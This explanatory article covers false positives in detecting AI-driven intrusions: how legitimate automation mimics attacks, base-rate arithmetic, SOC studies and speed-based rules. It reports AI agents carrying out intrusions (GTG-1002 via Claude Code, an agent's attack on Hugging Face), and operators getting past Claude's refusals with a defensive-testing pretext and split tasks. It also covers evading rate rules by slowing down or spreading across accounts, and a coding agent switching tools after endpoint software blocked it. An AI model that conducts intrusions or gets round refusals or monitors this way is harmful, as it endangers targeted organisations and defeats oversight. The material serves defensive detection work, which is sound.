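# False positives from legitimate automation when detecting AI-driven intrusions

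## AI-driven intrusions and the legitimate automation that resembles them

In an AI-driven intrusion, an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps of a break-in, with little human direction. The agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a command to run, and the program performs it and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. Over hours or days, the agent can map an organisation's systems, find a weakness, get in, collect passwords and use them to reach more machines.

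Organisations also run a lot of software that acts quickly on many machines without a person involved at each step. It deploys code, patches servers, copies invoices between applications and tests defences. Much of this activity leaves the same records as an intruder's. When a security system raises an alert over it, the alert is a false positive because there is no intrusion.

Automated attacks are far older than language models. MalwareTech's essay *Machine Speed is a lie* traces them back to the Morris worm of 1988 and to SQL Slammer, which in 2003 doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds. Conventional worms behave the same way on every machine they infect, so a single patch or shared signature can stop all the copies at once, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An agent that adapts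 at each step has no such fixed pattern, so defenders have to rely on more general features of its behaviour, many of which legitimate automation shares.

### From event to alert

Detection starts with telemetry, the records that hosts, networks, identity systems and cloud services keep of their activity. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, is a typical source. It writes a numbered record when a program starts (event 1), opens a network connection (event 3) or, if the administrator enables the option, looks up the address behind an internet name (event 22). Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software keeps similar records of program behaviour on a computer, and blocks or reports what its rules match. A record usually holds a time, an account, a machine, a program and perhaps the full command, but it has no field for the purpose of the activity.

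The next step is to write a rule, a condition that software checks against the records as they arrive. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unsanctioned AI agents on company computers, gives the example of a program that looks up the address of a language-model service and then starts a shell, which runs typed commands. Neither event means much alone, so the rule has to look for both records from the same program, in that order.

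Other rules count events. For example, a rule might raise an alert whenever one account logs on to more than 30 different servers within five minutes. An intruder who tries a stolen administrator password on 200 servers in that time triggers the alert, and so does a patching tool that logs on to the same 200 servers every Tuesday night. Both leave 200 logon records, each with an account name, a time and a destination.

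Rules of this kind matter more than they once did because many intruders no longer bring malicious files that a scanner could recognise, so defenders have to examine behaviour instead. The Hacker News cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, since the attackers used valid accounts and trusted tools.

Rules can run on the endpoint or in a central system that collects logs from the whole organisation, and the security company Elastic supplies both kinds. In Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of one security vendor's endpoint data, some rules block matching activity immediately and others silently record it for later. If a blocking rule matches by mistake, it stops someone's work before anyone has checked the match.

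When a match produces an alert, it goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates and closes security alerts. An analyst decides whether the alert is real by checking whose account was involved, whether anyone had scheduled the change, and what the program did just before. If the analyst believes the alert, the team declares an incident, others review it, and someone then has to remove the intruder and replace the stolen passwords. MalwareTech's essay estimates that this can take days in many organisations. It compares this with CrowdStrike's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to a second machine or higher privileges. Time that analysts spend on alerts about the patching tool leaves them less time to respond to a real intruder.

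### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known account of an AI-driven intrusion is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a coding agent built on its Claude models, to break into other organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

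The human operators picked the targets and built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks. Separate instances of the model then scanned networks, checked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and tested stolen passwords. The framework tracked progress and fed the results of one task into the next. Its tools were mostly ordinary open-source network scanners, password crackers and database exploitation kits.

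Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the task.

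At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published the rate as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day, so some press accounts may still give the original figure.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse this work. The operators got around that by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and saying the work was defensive testing. They also left the wider purpose out of each task, so that each one looked legitimate on its own. The pretext worked for a while because the individual steps of an authorised security test and an intrusion are largely the same, which also makes the two hard for the target's SOC to tell apart.

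All of this information comes from the model's provider, not from the victims' logs, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say Shibboleth* that a target's defender can record the network requests that arrive and the commands that run there, but not the attacking model's messages, its tool calls or the machine it works from. Nobody at a target could therefore have computed the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Anthropic also did not break the request rate down by target, and because the framework worked on several targets in parallel, any one of them may have received requests at a much lower rate than the one reported.

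Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes an autonomous agent system's intrusion into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion left more than 17,000 recorded events. A language model sorted the company's security signals, and the correlation among several of them, rather than any single record, revealed the attack.

### Speed, breadth and changes of method

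Defenders have used cases like these to propose three signs to look for in telemetry: speed, breadth, and a switch to another method when one fails.

Speed is the most obvious sign of an AI-driven intrusion. A person cannot type several commands a second for long and needs time to read the output. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reported a November 2025 case in which an attacker went from first access to full administrative control of an Amazon cloud environment in eight minutes. Netwrix's *System logs* (2026) describes a more specific sign of speed, in which a failed command is retried with corrected syntax almost at once.

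Breadth means the number of different systems, accounts or resources that one actor touches. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic described the model testing stolen credentials against internal interfaces, databases, container registries and logging systems to learn which credentials worked on which systems. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* explains that an agent tries every storage area because each attempt takes little effort, whereas a careful human intruder considers which one is worth opening. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the attacker in the eight-minute case compromised 19 separate cloud identities. The investigators' advice included watching for mass enumeration, the rapid listing of everything an account can reach.

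Changing method after a failure is supposed to distinguish an agent from a script. Ballmer (2026) writes in *Fingerprinting AI Attacks* that a conventional script runs a fixed sequence and breaks when it meets something unexpected, whereas an agent pauses, backs up and tries another route, still faster than a person would. GTG-1002 provides less direct evidence for this sign than for speed and breadth. Anthropic wrote that the framework adapted later requests to what earlier ones had found, but its report doesn't describe a specific blocked attempt and the alternative that replaced it.

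The evidence for these proposals is thin. Mittelsteadt and colleagues found only limited data on what advanced agents' operations look like at the network and endpoint level, and expect capable agents to stay below anomaly detectors' thresholds. Tracebit, Netwrix and Ballmer's employer LimaCharlie all sell security products. Netwrix concedes that a well-written script could produce every behavioural sign it lists, but that concession suits its business, because its product monitors changes to files and settings instead.

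### Kinds of legitimate automation

Legitimate automation is any program or agent that acts with the organisation's permission and without a person involved at each step. It often runs under a service account, an account for programs rather than people. Six kinds come up repeatedly in discussions of false positives.

**Infrastructure automation** tools such as Ansible and Terraform configure servers, networks and cloud resources from a written description. When an administrator changes one setting in a file, the tool may apply it to several hundred servers, many of them in parallel, so its activity is both fast and broad. When a step fails, the tool normally repeats it or stops with an error.

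**CI/CD pipelines** build, test and deploy software each time a developer changes the code. A pipeline may start fresh machines, download components, run thousands of tests, fetch stored passwords, install the result on production servers and then discard the machines it started. Like an AI-driven intrusion, it acts fast, and during deployment it can reach many systems. Its machines are also short-lived, like the swarm of sandboxes to which Hugging Face traced its intruder's actions.

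**Robotic process automation (RPA)** uses software robots that operate business applications through their ordinary screens and accounts, for example to copy invoice details from e-mail into an accounting system. A robot works faster and more steadily than a clerk and may run all night, so speed is the sign of an AI-driven intrusion that it shows most clearly. It generally keeps to a few applications and tends to fail or repeat itself if a screen changes.

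**Authorised automated penetration tests** are attacks an organisation commissions against itself to find weaknesses. The software scans the systems in scope, tries known exploits and guesses passwords, and it can show all three signs. The scanner Nmap sends requests with mechanical regularity, and sqlmap, which attacks databases through web forms, tries variations of an input until something works, as Netwrix notes. GTG-1002 relied on the same class of tools. The organisation's permission distinguishes a test from an intrusion, but that permission is recorded in a contract and doesn't appear in the telemetry.

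**Coding agents** are AI agents that write software and run commands on a developer's machine, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. They install components, run the program, read the error and try again. This makes them fast, and unlike a pipeline, they can try a different approach after a failure. Sophos recorded one switching to a different download tool after endpoint software blocked the first. Most of their activity stays on one computer, though an agent may have the same access as the developer's account.

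**Defenders' AI agents** investigate alerts, search logs and look up accounts across the organisation, and some can also isolate a machine. They are designed to work quickly and across many systems. Hugging Face used such agents to analyse the record of an intrusion into its own systems, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Agents can also adapt later actions to earlier results, which is why Splunk's *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep* calls an AI agent a distinct actor on the network and not merely a faster script.

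The table gives the usual pattern for each kind, but set-ups vary. An administrator can configure most of these tools to run more slowly or on fewer machines.

| Activity | Speed | Breadth | Another method after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven intrusion (GTG-1002) | Several operations per second at peak | About 30 organisations; many internal services in a breached one | Later steps adapted to earlier results |
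| Infrastructure automation | High | High, often every server | Rare; repeats the step or stops |
| CI/CD pipeline | High | High during deployment | Rare; repeats the step or stops |
| RPA | Above a clerk's pace | Low, a few applications | Rare |
| Authorised automated penetration test | High | High within the agreed scope | Common |
| Coding agent | High, with pauses | Usually one machine | Common |
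| Defenders' AI agent | High | High, across logs and machines | Common |

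## What counts as a false positive, and why rare attacks produce so many

A patching tool that logs on to 200 servers every Tuesday night causes false positives even when the rule correctly detects one account reaching many servers quickly. SOCs often count these alerts together with detection errors, which makes their false-positive counts hard to interpret.

### Misfires, benign positives and unsafe permissions

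In a misfire, the behaviour that the rule describes never took place. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) includes an interview with an analyst whose customer sold a "drop table", apparently a piece of folding furniture. Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale raised an alert for a database attack. Expel, which runs security monitoring for other companies, describes a login flagged as coming from outside the United States when the address was in Kentucky.

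A benign positive is an alert on behaviour that did take place and that the organisation permitted, as with the patching tool. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gives another example, in which a bulk transfer may be data theft on one host and a scheduled backup on the next. Expel expects most alerts from behavioural rules to be benign positives. Nearly all rules for AI-driven intrusions are behavioural, so benign positives are the main concern here.

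Some permitted behaviour is also unsafe. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about detection tools that correctly report outdated versions of Java, which many companies keep because old applications need them. There is no intrusion and the company has accepted the risk, but an attacker could still use the weakness. Automation creates similar cases. A deployment job may put an administrator's password into a command, leaving a copy in the logs. An analyst who closes the resulting alert as harmless is right that nobody has broken in, but the password is still in the logs.

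Microsoft Sentinel, which collects logs and manages alerts, requires analysts to choose one of five reasons when they close an incident: true positive, benign positive (the activity looked suspicious but was expected), false positive from incorrect rule logic, false positive from incorrect data, or undetermined. The drop-table alert is a false positive from incorrect logic, and the patching tool's alert is a benign positive. Microsoft's examples of benign positives include a penetration test and an administrator who raises an account's privileges to deploy a legitimate change. Sentinel has no separate reason for permitted but unsafe behaviour, so the job that leaks a password would probably be labelled a benign positive, like the harmless patch run.

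*Reduce time to response with classification* (Saban, 2022) describes a similar scheme for Microsoft's Defender products, with one class for false positives and another for "informational, expected activity". The choice of label affects whether analysts should expect to see the alert again. They generally don't want a false positive to recur, but they should expect alerts about permitted activity to return, because an attacker might cause the next one.

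Even Microsoft doesn't always distinguish false positives from benign positives. Its guide to handling false positives in Sentinel lists the normal activity of service accounts and intentional scans from known addresses as common causes, although both would be benign positives on the menu for closing incidents. WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* tells analysts to choose "false positive" when a detection was wrong, but also when the same alert keeps appearing and has no security relevance. A nightly backup could therefore count as a false positive in one product and as accepted behaviour in another, so the two products' totals can't be safely compared.

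### Three questions about one alert

An alert's classification also depends on what the SOC wants the rule to detect. The table lists five ways one account could log on to 200 servers within five minutes.

| Who or what is logging on | Is this an intrusion? | Is this AI-driven? | Is this allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patching tool | No | No | Yes |
| A criminal's ordinary script, with a stolen password | Yes | No | No |
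| An AI agent in a commissioned penetration test | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employee's coding agent that the company has not approved | No | Yes | No |
| An AI agent in an AI-driven intrusion | Yes | Yes | No |

For a team looking for intruders, the unapproved coding agent is a false positive and the criminal's script is a true positive. For a team enforcing the company's rules on AI tools, the agent is a true positive. If someone sold the same detection rule as a way to catch AI-driven attacks, the script would strictly be a false positive, though few customers would complain. A vendor who reports that 90 per cent of alerts were correct has to say whether they were correct about intruders, violations of company rules or AI-driven attacks.

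Published false-positive rates depend on analysts' judgements, which can be wrong. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a security problem. They answered correctly in 83 per cent of cases. Larger collections of labels have the same weakness. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, released a million incidents that customers' analysts had graded as true, benign or false positives. When an incident had conflicting grades, they used the majority grade for training and treated ties as true positives.

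### The base-rate argument

When intrusions are rare, even an accurate rule produces mostly false alerts, because it has far more chances to misjudge harmless activity than to catch an attack. This would be true even if every event were labeled correctly.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces its argument with a medical test. The test is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, the share of the population that has the disease.

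Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events, two of them hostile. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions with the same false-alarm rate, 58 per cent of its alarms are still real. But if it wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

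The same calculation works for automated sessions, each of which is one run of a program or agent. It needs the base rate π, which is the share of sessions that are hostile; the recall R, the share of hostile sessions that raise an alert; and the false-positive rate F, the share of harmless sessions that raise one. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

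The numerator is the share of all sessions that are hostile and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also raise one.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000,000 automated sessions a day, 10 of them hostile, and its detection rule has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. On an average day, the rule flags 9.5 hostile sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is just under 1 per cent. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes, a day's alerts take 168 hours, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of 21 analysts.

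A rule with perfect recall would find half a session more per day, and precision would still be just under 1 per cent. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

For half the alerts to be real, the rule could make only about ten mistakes per million harmless sessions. Legitimate automation makes that harder by adding harmless sessions. If the organisation's own automation alone doubled, false alerts would double to 2,000 a day and precision would fall by half. If there were instead 100 hostile sessions a day, precision would rise to 8.7 per cent with the same rule. Axelsson doubted in 2000 that intrusions would grow as fast as audit data, but that was a guess, and cheap automated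 attacks could prove it wrong.

The formula also shows why a test made up only of attacks can't establish precision. Barbieri and colleagues ran 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack against AI agents defending a small network, and the agents contained the attack in 13. The trials provide useful evidence about recall and response, but no value for F, because they did not measure how often the agents would block legitimate activity in normal operation.

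The result also depends on the unit being counted. The ten hostile sessions might all belong to one break-in, and the SOC needs only one good alert to start investigating. If a rule caught 30 per cent of hostile sessions and its misses were independent, it would have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten. The SOC could then use a much stricter rule, which would raise fewer false alerts. Axelsson acknowledged that his choice of ten records per event avoided this problem, and that different attacks might need different units. The 97 per cent figure also relies on the misses being independent, and they may not be, because an intruder who uses the same method in all ten sessions may escape the rule every time.

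### Automation repeats its false alerts

False alerts are not independent either. The patching tool may set off the logon rule every time it runs, while a software robot that copies invoices never does. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent is an average across harmless sessions, and the chance of an alert can differ widely from one session to another. The formula still gives the correct average number of false alerts, but it doesn't show which sessions they come from.

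Suppose the patching tool causes 600 of the 1,000 false alerts in the worked case, a backup job causes 200 and a vulnerability scanner causes 100. If the SOC excludes these three jobs from the rule, 100 false alerts remain and precision rises to 8.7 per cent. This takes perhaps an afternoon and improves precision as much as cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would.

The exceptions may also exempt an intruder's sessions. If someone steals the patching tool's account and runs five of the ten hostile sessions through it, the rule catches an average of 4.75 hostile sessions instead of 9.5. The alert queue looks better than before, and it doesn't show the missed sessions. Exceptions can also remain after the reason for them is gone. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes them as accumulating and persisting in collections of detection rules.

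Repetition can also help analysts recognize false positives. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) assume that a faulty setting or a change in normal activity can cause many alerts, but usually from only one or a few rules, while an attack with several steps is more likely to trigger different rules close together. They also assume that automated tasks tend to raise alerts at regular intervals. AI agents fit these patterns less well than scheduled jobs do, because a coding agent starts when a developer asks for something and may take different steps each time.

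### What two SOC studies found

Two studies from before the spread of coding agents give some idea of how many false alerts are benign positives. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's claim, not a measurement. The analyst told the interviewers that 99 per cent of the SOC's alarms were false and that the team still had to look at them. Of the practitioners surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Individual estimates varied widely. One person found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

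Based on their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues attributed most of the reported false positives to "benign triggers", their term for benign positives, but they did not measure the share. One team, for example, investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and traced it to a new security tool that nobody had told them about. The researchers recruited participants through their contacts and drew heavily on security companies, so the study is better evidence of how analysts classify alerts than of how often each class occurs.

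In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied actual alert logs with the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose network has more than 17,000 active users. The full collection holds 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. To identify the causes, they examined the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022, an average of about 25,000 a day. Two SOC analysts helped them go through each category of alert and identify the permitted activity.

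They traced 48.91 per cent of the alerts to benign triggers. Another 27.37 per cent came from attacks that failed, and 0.01 per cent from attacks that succeeded. They could not explain the remaining 23.72 per cent. The benign share is a minimum, because they counted only cases with clear evidence. But it includes about 2.7 million messages that had nothing to do with attacks, mostly reports of failures in the logging system. Without those, permitted behaviour that resembled an attack accounts for roughly 30 per cent of all alerts.

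Three causes produced about 94 per cent of the 7.06 million benign triggers: tests and scans by outside security firms (2.69 million), logging failures (2.55 million), and outside websites hosted on the centre's own machines (1.41 million). Of the alerts from security firms, 92 per cent concerned a single vulnerability, Log4j, in early 2022. A handful of exceptions could have removed most of these alerts, but the centre would then have ignored anything else that came from the same addresses.

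Real alerts clustered even more. Of the 1,114 alerts that made up the 0.01 per cent, 1,101 came from one intrusion in November 2021. The attacker entered through a database that had an account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. All of these alerts came after the break-in. The other two successful attacks in the period produced 13 alerts between them, so without the November alerts, real alerts would have been about one in a million. One of those two attacks was an internal account used to mine cryptocurrency, which broke the centre's policy but involved no outside intruder.

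Recall was also lower than the 0.95 in the worked case. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from users or other sources. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the study did not cover alerts from endpoint software, which might have caught some of the four.

Gaps in the centre's own records contributed to the problem. When Yang and colleagues ranked the attacking addresses by the number of days they were active, the top one, at 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the centre's automatic blocking but had not documented. The blocking system was meant to act only on high-confidence patterns, yet about 39 per cent of the alerts it handled were benign triggers.

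One research centre with an unusually open network doesn't represent companies in general, and newer figures don't solve this problem. Uetz and colleagues include a week of data from a real enterprise, in which six rules of one open-source detection tool raised 15,060 alerts. But the week includes an attack the researchers simulated, so its proportion of real alerts can't be used to estimate how often intrusions occur. For the general claim that most alerts are false, they still cite Alahmadi and colleagues.

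## Speed as a sign of intrusion

The rule that flags the patching tool's 200 logons is a speed limit. Such a rule raises an alert when one identity performs more than N actions within T seconds. The identity may be an account, an access key or a network address, and an action is usually one record in a log. Whoever writes the rule chooses all of these, and small choices can affect which activity raises an alert. For example, if the software counts in fixed one-minute blocks with a limit of 100, a burst of 160 actions split evenly between two blocks raises no alert.

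People draw three conclusions from an alert about a high rate of API calls: that no human could have made the calls, that a program made them, and that a hostile AI made them. If an account makes 360 calls in a minute, nobody typed them one by one. A program almost certainly made them, though a person may have triggered several with one click, because a page in a cloud provider's web console makes calls as it loads. But Terraform, a criminal's script and an AI agent are all programs, and the call rate doesn't show which of them was running or who had permission.

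Investigators who have identified AI attackers relied on evidence other than speed. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into a server, stole cloud keys from it and used them to reach and copy an internal database. Clark noted that sophisticated scripts are also fast and work in parallel. He attributed the attack to an AI agent because of what the commands contained, including a stray planning note in Chinese ("see what else we can do") and a request for a database table that the attacker had no evidence existed. In a second case, described in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026), the attacker followed a reference hidden in an error message that a human reader would have skipped.

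Pasquini and colleagues went further and tried to identify the model behind an attack. Their decoy services make an attacker write a piece of text, such as a change record, before giving it a password. From that text and any model name the agent declared, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. Identifying the model doesn't show whether the agent's operator had permission to attack.

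### What automation writes in a minute

A **cloud deployment** leaves records in the provider's log of API calls, the requests through which programs control a service. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), this log is called CloudTrail, and AWS's limits on calls show how fast it can fill. According to *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, an account has an allowance of 100 calls for reading the settings of its virtual machines, and AWS adds 20 more every second. An account with a full allowance could therefore make 1,300 such calls in the first minute and 1,200 in every minute after that. AWS also limits how many machines an account can start, to 1,000 at once and then two more a second. One call can start many machines, so a very large change may leave only a short log.

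Terraform runs ten operations at a time by default, as David Adams explained in the forum thread *AWS API Request Limits* (2016). Before it changes anything, it reads the current state of what it manages. Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, warns that these reads can use up a customer's rate limit even when Terraform is only previewing changes. In *How to apply terraform modules 50 at a time, for example*, the user omar.el.said reported often exceeding a limit of 100 calls a second because more than 100 parts of a configuration made the same request at once. When AWS refuses a call for exceeding a rate limit, CloudTrail records an error, and the program usually waits and retries, which adds another entry.

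A **CI/CD job** generates records in at least two logs. On the build machine, endpoint software records the start of each compiler, test and download tool. The rate depends on the project, but a job that starts five programs a second would produce 300 of these records a minute. When the job deploys its result, it also generates records in the cloud log. The forum post *AWS API throttling and Terraform behaviour* describes a pipeline that takes hours to update interfaces with more than 500 endpoints each. The post attributes the delay to AWS limits of five requests a second per account and ten a second in total (300 and 600 a minute). If that diagnosis is right, the pipeline sends requests at close to its limit for hours.

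IBM suggests dividing large Terraform runs among several AWS accounts, because each has its own quota. This also lowers the count measured by a speed rule for each account, and an intruder with several stolen accounts could divide their activity in the same way.

An **RPA robot** can be much slower. The business application it operates records its activity, typically logging an opened invoice or a saved payment but not each click. If a robot needs 15 seconds per invoice and the application writes three records for each one, the robot produces 12 records a minute. That may be ten times a clerk's pace, but it is far below any limit that would suit a cloud deployment.

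### A deployment and ten AI agents

Suppose a deployment makes 360 calls a minute. An AI agent that waits five seconds for its model before each call makes 12 a minute. Ten such agents on the same stolen account make 120.

| Limit per minute | Deployment (360) | One agent (12) | Ten agents (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| 200 | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| 400 | No alert | No alert | No alert |

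Any limit low enough to flag the ten agents, which make 120 calls a minute together, would also flag the deployment, which makes 360. The intruder would need 31 agents to exceed the deployment's rate, and if each agent used its own stolen account, the rule would register only 12 calls a minute per account.

Counting calls over a longer window helps in some cases. If the deployment finishes in five minutes, it makes 1,800 calls, while the ten agents make 7,200 in an hour. A limit of 5,000 calls an hour would then flag only the agents. But the agents would work for about 42 minutes before reaching the limit, and monitoring software that runs all day would reach it too.

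The five-second wait is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. According to MalwareTech, leading models output 30 to 400 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At those rates, a 150-token command would take between five seconds and about 0.4 seconds to write. At the fastest rate, if commands ran instantly and the model wrote nothing else, one agent could make 160 calls a minute, and ten could make 1,600. An agent can also write a script that makes hundreds of calls in one step, and the log then records calls at the script's speed. An AI intruder may therefore be slower or faster than the deployment.

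Recorded intrusions have been both fast and slow. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002 peaked at several requests a second, which would exceed a limit of 100 a minute if the requests all reached one target. The intrusion at Hugging Face was slower on average. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or 2.7 a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on the busiest day, or 5.3 a minute. The deployment in the example would make that many calls in 21 minutes.

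These averages don't show any short bursts. Hugging Face also reconstructed the actions largely from logs on an outside machine that the agent had taken over, so the actions don't correspond directly to records on Hugging Face's own systems. Still, an intruder who stayed just below 100 actions a minute could have performed all 17,600 in about three hours.

Sysdig's May case shows how loosely people use the word "speed". Sysdig later wrote that there was "no hesitation between steps, no latency". Clark's article describes the pace on the last server both as a block of commands every ten seconds and as "sub-second". The five commands he timestamps are 8 to 22 seconds apart. His timeline also puts 48 minutes between the end of the attacker's first session and the first use of the stolen cloud keys, although his text puts four minutes between the theft and that first use. Much of the attack was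 quick by human standards, but the commands on the last server would have stayed far below a limit of 100 a minute.

### Rates in published rules

Security vendors publish rate-based detection rules, often with a list of the harmless activity that triggers them. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) covers Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The rule is meant to detect someone who sends a model many similar queries to find out whether particular data was in its training set. It raises an alert when one identity makes 500 or more successful calls to one model within a short window. Elastic warns that automated agents, chat applications, evaluation pipelines and load tests "will exceed any fixed threshold", and acknowledges that an attacker can evade the rule by slowing down or spreading the queries over several accounts.

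Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* covers the reconnaissance that often follows a break-in by counting calls that list or describe cloud resources in ten-second windows. Elastic names administrators and automated systems as sources of false positives and, in a longer guide, adds inventory tools, compliance checks and monitoring systems. Terraform could also trigger the rule when it reads the current state of resources. Elastic gives the rule a low severity, which is sensible because so many ordinary tools produce the same pattern.

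Two other rules count different objects instead of repeated calls, so they measure breadth as well as speed. Elastic's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* raises an alert when one identity reads 20 or more different secrets, such as passwords and keys, in a short time. A deployment that fetches a password for each of 25 services would trigger it, and Elastic suggests exempting known behaviour that causes false positives. The attacker in Sysdig's May case made 12 calls for secrets in 22 seconds, which Clark describes as redundant, and probably would not have triggered it.

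Elastic's *AWS S3 Rapid Bucket Posture API Calls from a Single Principal* sets a limit of 15 storage areas in one window. detection.fyi, a site that republishes detection rules, labels it "Noise: High". The rule counts separately for each combination of identity and network address, so an attacker can also stay below the limit by spreading requests across addresses. The 12 calls in the May case came from 11 addresses, so no address made more than two.

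Splunk's documentation for its *AWS Excessive Security Scanning* rule, which uses a threshold of 50 API calls by one user, lists no known false positives. Many companies scan their own cloud accounts, so the empty entry more likely means that nobody had documented the false positives than that none occur.

### Where a speed limit works

Speed rules are most justified for accounts that only people use, because any sign of a program using them is suspicious. A payroll clerk can't open 100 personnel files in a minute, so if the clerk's account does, someone has probably given a program access to it. The same reasoning applies to a system where no automation runs, such as an archive that two employees consult by hand.

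The precision of a speed limit can depend heavily on the kind of account it monitors. Suppose 10 in every million sessions are hostile, and half of those break the limit. On accounts that only people use, perhaps one harmless session in 100,000 also breaks it, so a third of the alerts are real. On service accounts, 30 per cent of harmless sessions might break the same limit, so only about one alert in 60,000 would be real. Recall is the same in both cases. These rates are assumptions, but even a tenth of this difference would justify separate rules for the two kinds of account.

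This makes some common advice hard to apply. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends monitoring for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". Service accounts are supposed to run quickly and continuously, so a fixed speed threshold would flag many of them for normal activity. The advice is more useful for an account that normally makes a few calls a day, but the SOC must know that account's baseline.

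It is also hard to keep an account free of automation. A mail program checks for new messages by itself, and a coding agent usually acts under the account of the developer using it. The rule has to exclude background actions such as mail checks, and it is much less useful for developers who use agents. Even on a clerk's account, the program might be a macro that the clerk installed to save time. The SOC would still want to know about the macro, but as a breach of company rules rather than an intrusion.

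### Hutchins's objection to "machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, argued in September 2026 that "machine speed" describes very few attacks. He writes that most attacks are already automated, and that the phrase usually refers to the part of a ransomware or espionage attack that people still carry out by hand, between first getting into the network and taking control of it. He thinks a simple script could automate most of that work, and that criminals haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough. He also regards language models as one of the slowest forms of automation, writing that the WannaCry worm of 2017 could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

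Intruders in CrowdStrike's data took 29 minutes on average to get beyond their first foothold, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Hutchins does not attribute this speed to AI. The average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and he finds little evidence that AI caused the rest of the decline.

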